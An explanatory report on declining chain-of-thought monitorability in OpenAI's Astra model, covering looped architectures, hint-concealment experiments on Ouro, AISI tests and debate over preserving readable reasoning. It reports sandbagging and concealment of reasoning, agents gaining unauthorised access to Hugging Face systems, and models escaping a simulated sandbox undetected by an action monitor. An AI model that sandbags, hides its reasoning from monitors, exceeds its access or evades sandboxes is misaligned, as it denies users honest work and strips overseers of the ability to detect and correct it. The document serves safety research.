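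On 1 September, two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. It cited a person familiar with the model's development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

The report alarmed safety researchers because Korbak and colleagues had named such architectures as a threat to monitoring. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote their paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, wrote that the reported design might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He mainly feared that later models would do nearly all their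 reasoning in activations. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first called the news very bad but was relieved by Pachocki's figure.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's | OpenAI, from its own tests |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki |
| Astra reuses its layers | The Information, citing an unnamed source |
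| Looping caused most of the drop in monitorability | Suspected by some outsiders, denied by OpenAI staff |

*Astra is hard to monitor* treats the third claim as settled and says that OpenAI admits to a limited amount of looping. The OpenAI employees it quotes are less specific. They deny that Astra reasons mainly in activations and that architecture explains the drop, but they don't describe the technique. The technology site Sify reports that Raschka, who has written about looped designs, considers the link to Astra's monitorability much weaker than some headlines suggested.

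Tomek Korbak, who was working at OpenAI when it released Astra, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence. He reported that Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Across several generations of models, this control was also strongly correlated with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Pachocki adds that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and this supervision may indirectly shape the reasoning too.

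According to the commentary, greater ability probably doesn't explain the whole drop, which was larger than the earlier trend predicted. OpenAI had also reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning. It is reasonable to suspect another cause, but this evidence doesn't identify one.

Astra differs from Sol in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much ability OpenAI would have had to give up to keep the reasoning as revealing as before. Measuring that would take two versions of a model that differed only in the feature suspected of making the reasoning less revealing.

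### Experiments with looped models

Researchers outside OpenAI can't change Astra's depth, but they can change the depth of small open models. In October, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested the 1.4-billion and 2.6-billion-parameter versions of Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, at different depths. Ouro normally makes four passes through its layers, and the paper also tested it with six and eight.

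The evaluation used a form of hint test on eight sets of questions. In five of them, the hint was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. A monitor then checked whether the model acknowledged in its chain of thought that it had relied on the hint. In the stress tests, the prompt included an instruction to conceal the hint or to evade a monitor.

A model may solve some questions without the hint, so the team first estimated the share of right answers that the hint must have caused:

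share caused by hint = [P(right, with hint) − P(right, without hint)] / P(right, with hint)

monitorability = share of right answers with the hint that the monitor flags / share caused by hint, capped at 1

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it. The hint caused at least half of the right answers, so a monitor that flags 30% of all the right answers scores 0.30/0.50, or 60%.

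The smaller Ouro model produced these scores when the prompt told it to conceal the hint:

| Questions | Four passes | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |

Scores on the other five sets stayed fairly stable. Neither changes in accuracy nor response length explained the declines. In some examples, the deeper model relied on the user's guess without saying so, either presenting the guess as an independent check on its answer or not mentioning it.

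The logic result is striking but comes from at most 50 questions, with four attempts at each. Eight passes is also twice Ouro's normal setting, which may account for some of the change. Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. Differences in training make that comparison noisy, but it is evidence against the architecture alone explaining why Astra is harder to monitor.

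The results are also a poor guide to how large the effect would be in Astra. At its normal setting, the larger Ouro model already applies 192 layers per token, counting repeats, and the experiment doubled that. The declines appeared only when concealment was requested in the prompt.

### Better prediction, less need to write

In November, OpenAI published its study of what makes models harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without written text, but so did lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity in nearly every new base model, so a ban on looping wouldn't stop models from getting better at reasoning without written text.

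The study linked its other proxy, control over the chain of thought, to reinforcement learning and to training on model-written text. Both proxies measure what a model can do, but a model that could solve a problem silently may still write out every step, and it may have no reason to leave anything out even if it could.

Because of the link with perplexity, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that every leading developer should publish how its models' perplexity scores relate to the difficulty of the problems they can solve without a chain of thought. Outsiders could then see whether a new model depended more or less on written reasoning than its perplexity would predict. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published perplexity scores for their models.

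The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese technology news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in these tests, Astra solved mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. By the same measure of difficulty, the previous best among the tested models was about six minutes.

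An earlier AISI estimate, which OpenAI included in its system card, put Astra at around 30 minutes. AISI warned at the time that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. But even 15 minutes would be more than double the previous best. The jump is hard to attribute to depth alone if Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, although nobody knows how much extra depth a harder problem requires.

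AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content without being asked.

### Deliberately poor work

Sandbagging is closer to an ordinary user's concerns than a simulated escape, because the person who asked for the work gets a worse result. OpenAI's tests showed that Astra could hide sandbagging when told to. It is less clear whether Astra ever does this unprompted, though *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Marcus Williams of OpenAI as writing that it feels as if the model sometimes does.

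Such a failure can be very hard to see in a single transcript. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hard coding tasks when it tries and 12% when it secretly holds back. It then fails 80% of the tasks when trying and 88% when holding back, so a failed task is only 1.1 times as likely when it holds back. A monitor that reads one failed attempt gets almost no evidence of holding back unless the text reveals it.

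Comparing results across many similar tasks could reveal the gap without access to the reasoning. The commentary similarly notes that results alone can expose a model that fails at tasks it should be able to do.

### Whether to protect readable reasoning

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it would not accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models were aligned. It did not specify the limit. Researchers disagree about how much ability developers should give up to keep the reasoning readable, and how long doing so will be worth the effort.

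Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability. The investigation of an incident earlier in 2026 offers practical support for his view. OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports that his team relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on grounds of accountability that AI systems must not become harder for people to scrutinise as they become more capable.

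Keeping a model's reasoning readable could mean passing up a better architecture, or releasing an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls during training. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider both. A company that takes these steps alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. That is why Pachocki warned of a race, and why several researchers want a commitment that covers all the leading developers.

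Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, thinks that relying on readable chains of thought is bound to fail eventually. He considers the technique too fragile for the industry to organise itself around, and wants much broader work on making models understandable. A colleague who posts as "roon" agrees that the technique will break, and predicts that within a year monitors based on models' internal activity will be at least as good as those that read chains of thought. Greenblatt doubts that this research will mature so quickly, and adds that the new monitors could overtake chain-of-thought monitors just because chain-of-thought monitors had stopped working. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that a method's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, while it is still useful and has no replacement.

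OpenAI already uses some other evidence. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the internal monitoring in place by late October. Probes of the model's activations came first, followed by a model that reviews the activity, automated investigations and a human response. Yuan and colleagues' probe gives reason for both hope and caution about using probes, because it detected wrong answers well but nobody could tell from it what the mistake was.

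Monitors that check a model's actions also seem to be becoming less dependable, AISI's December tests suggest. AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. A newer model, which AISI identifies only as DERWENT, reached 32%.

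The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, which fits OpenAI's finding that action monitors remain hard to evade in more demanding tests.

These results favour keeping the reasoning readable for now, because the alternatives have their own weaknesses and a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions has two chances to detect a problem. But they don't support an unconditional commitment, which Korbak and colleagues warned could rule out training that would make models' reasoning safer. If models keep solving harder problems without writing out their reasoning, developers' efforts to keep it readable will also preserve evidence about fewer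 and fewer tasks.

### Ordinary mistakes

Most tests of Astra measured whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour or concealment, often after researchers had told the model to hide it. A user checking a calculation has an easier task, because the model has not been told to deceive.

A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning can also write a proof on request. The proof may not describe how the model found the answer, but a mathematician can still check whether each line follows. The decline in monitorability may therefore matter very little for checking proofs. It could matter more when the user relies on the trace itself, because a shorter trace contains fewer intermediate results, and the user can't see a mistake in a step that was left out.

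Neither OpenAI's comparison with Sol nor AISI's figures show which effect is larger. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't show this either, because the hints in its most affected tasks were correct answers, so there was no error for a critic to find. A direct test would compare judges' errors on answers from Astra and Sol, with and without access to the reasoning. Outside researchers would need OpenAI's help to run it because they can't see the full traces.
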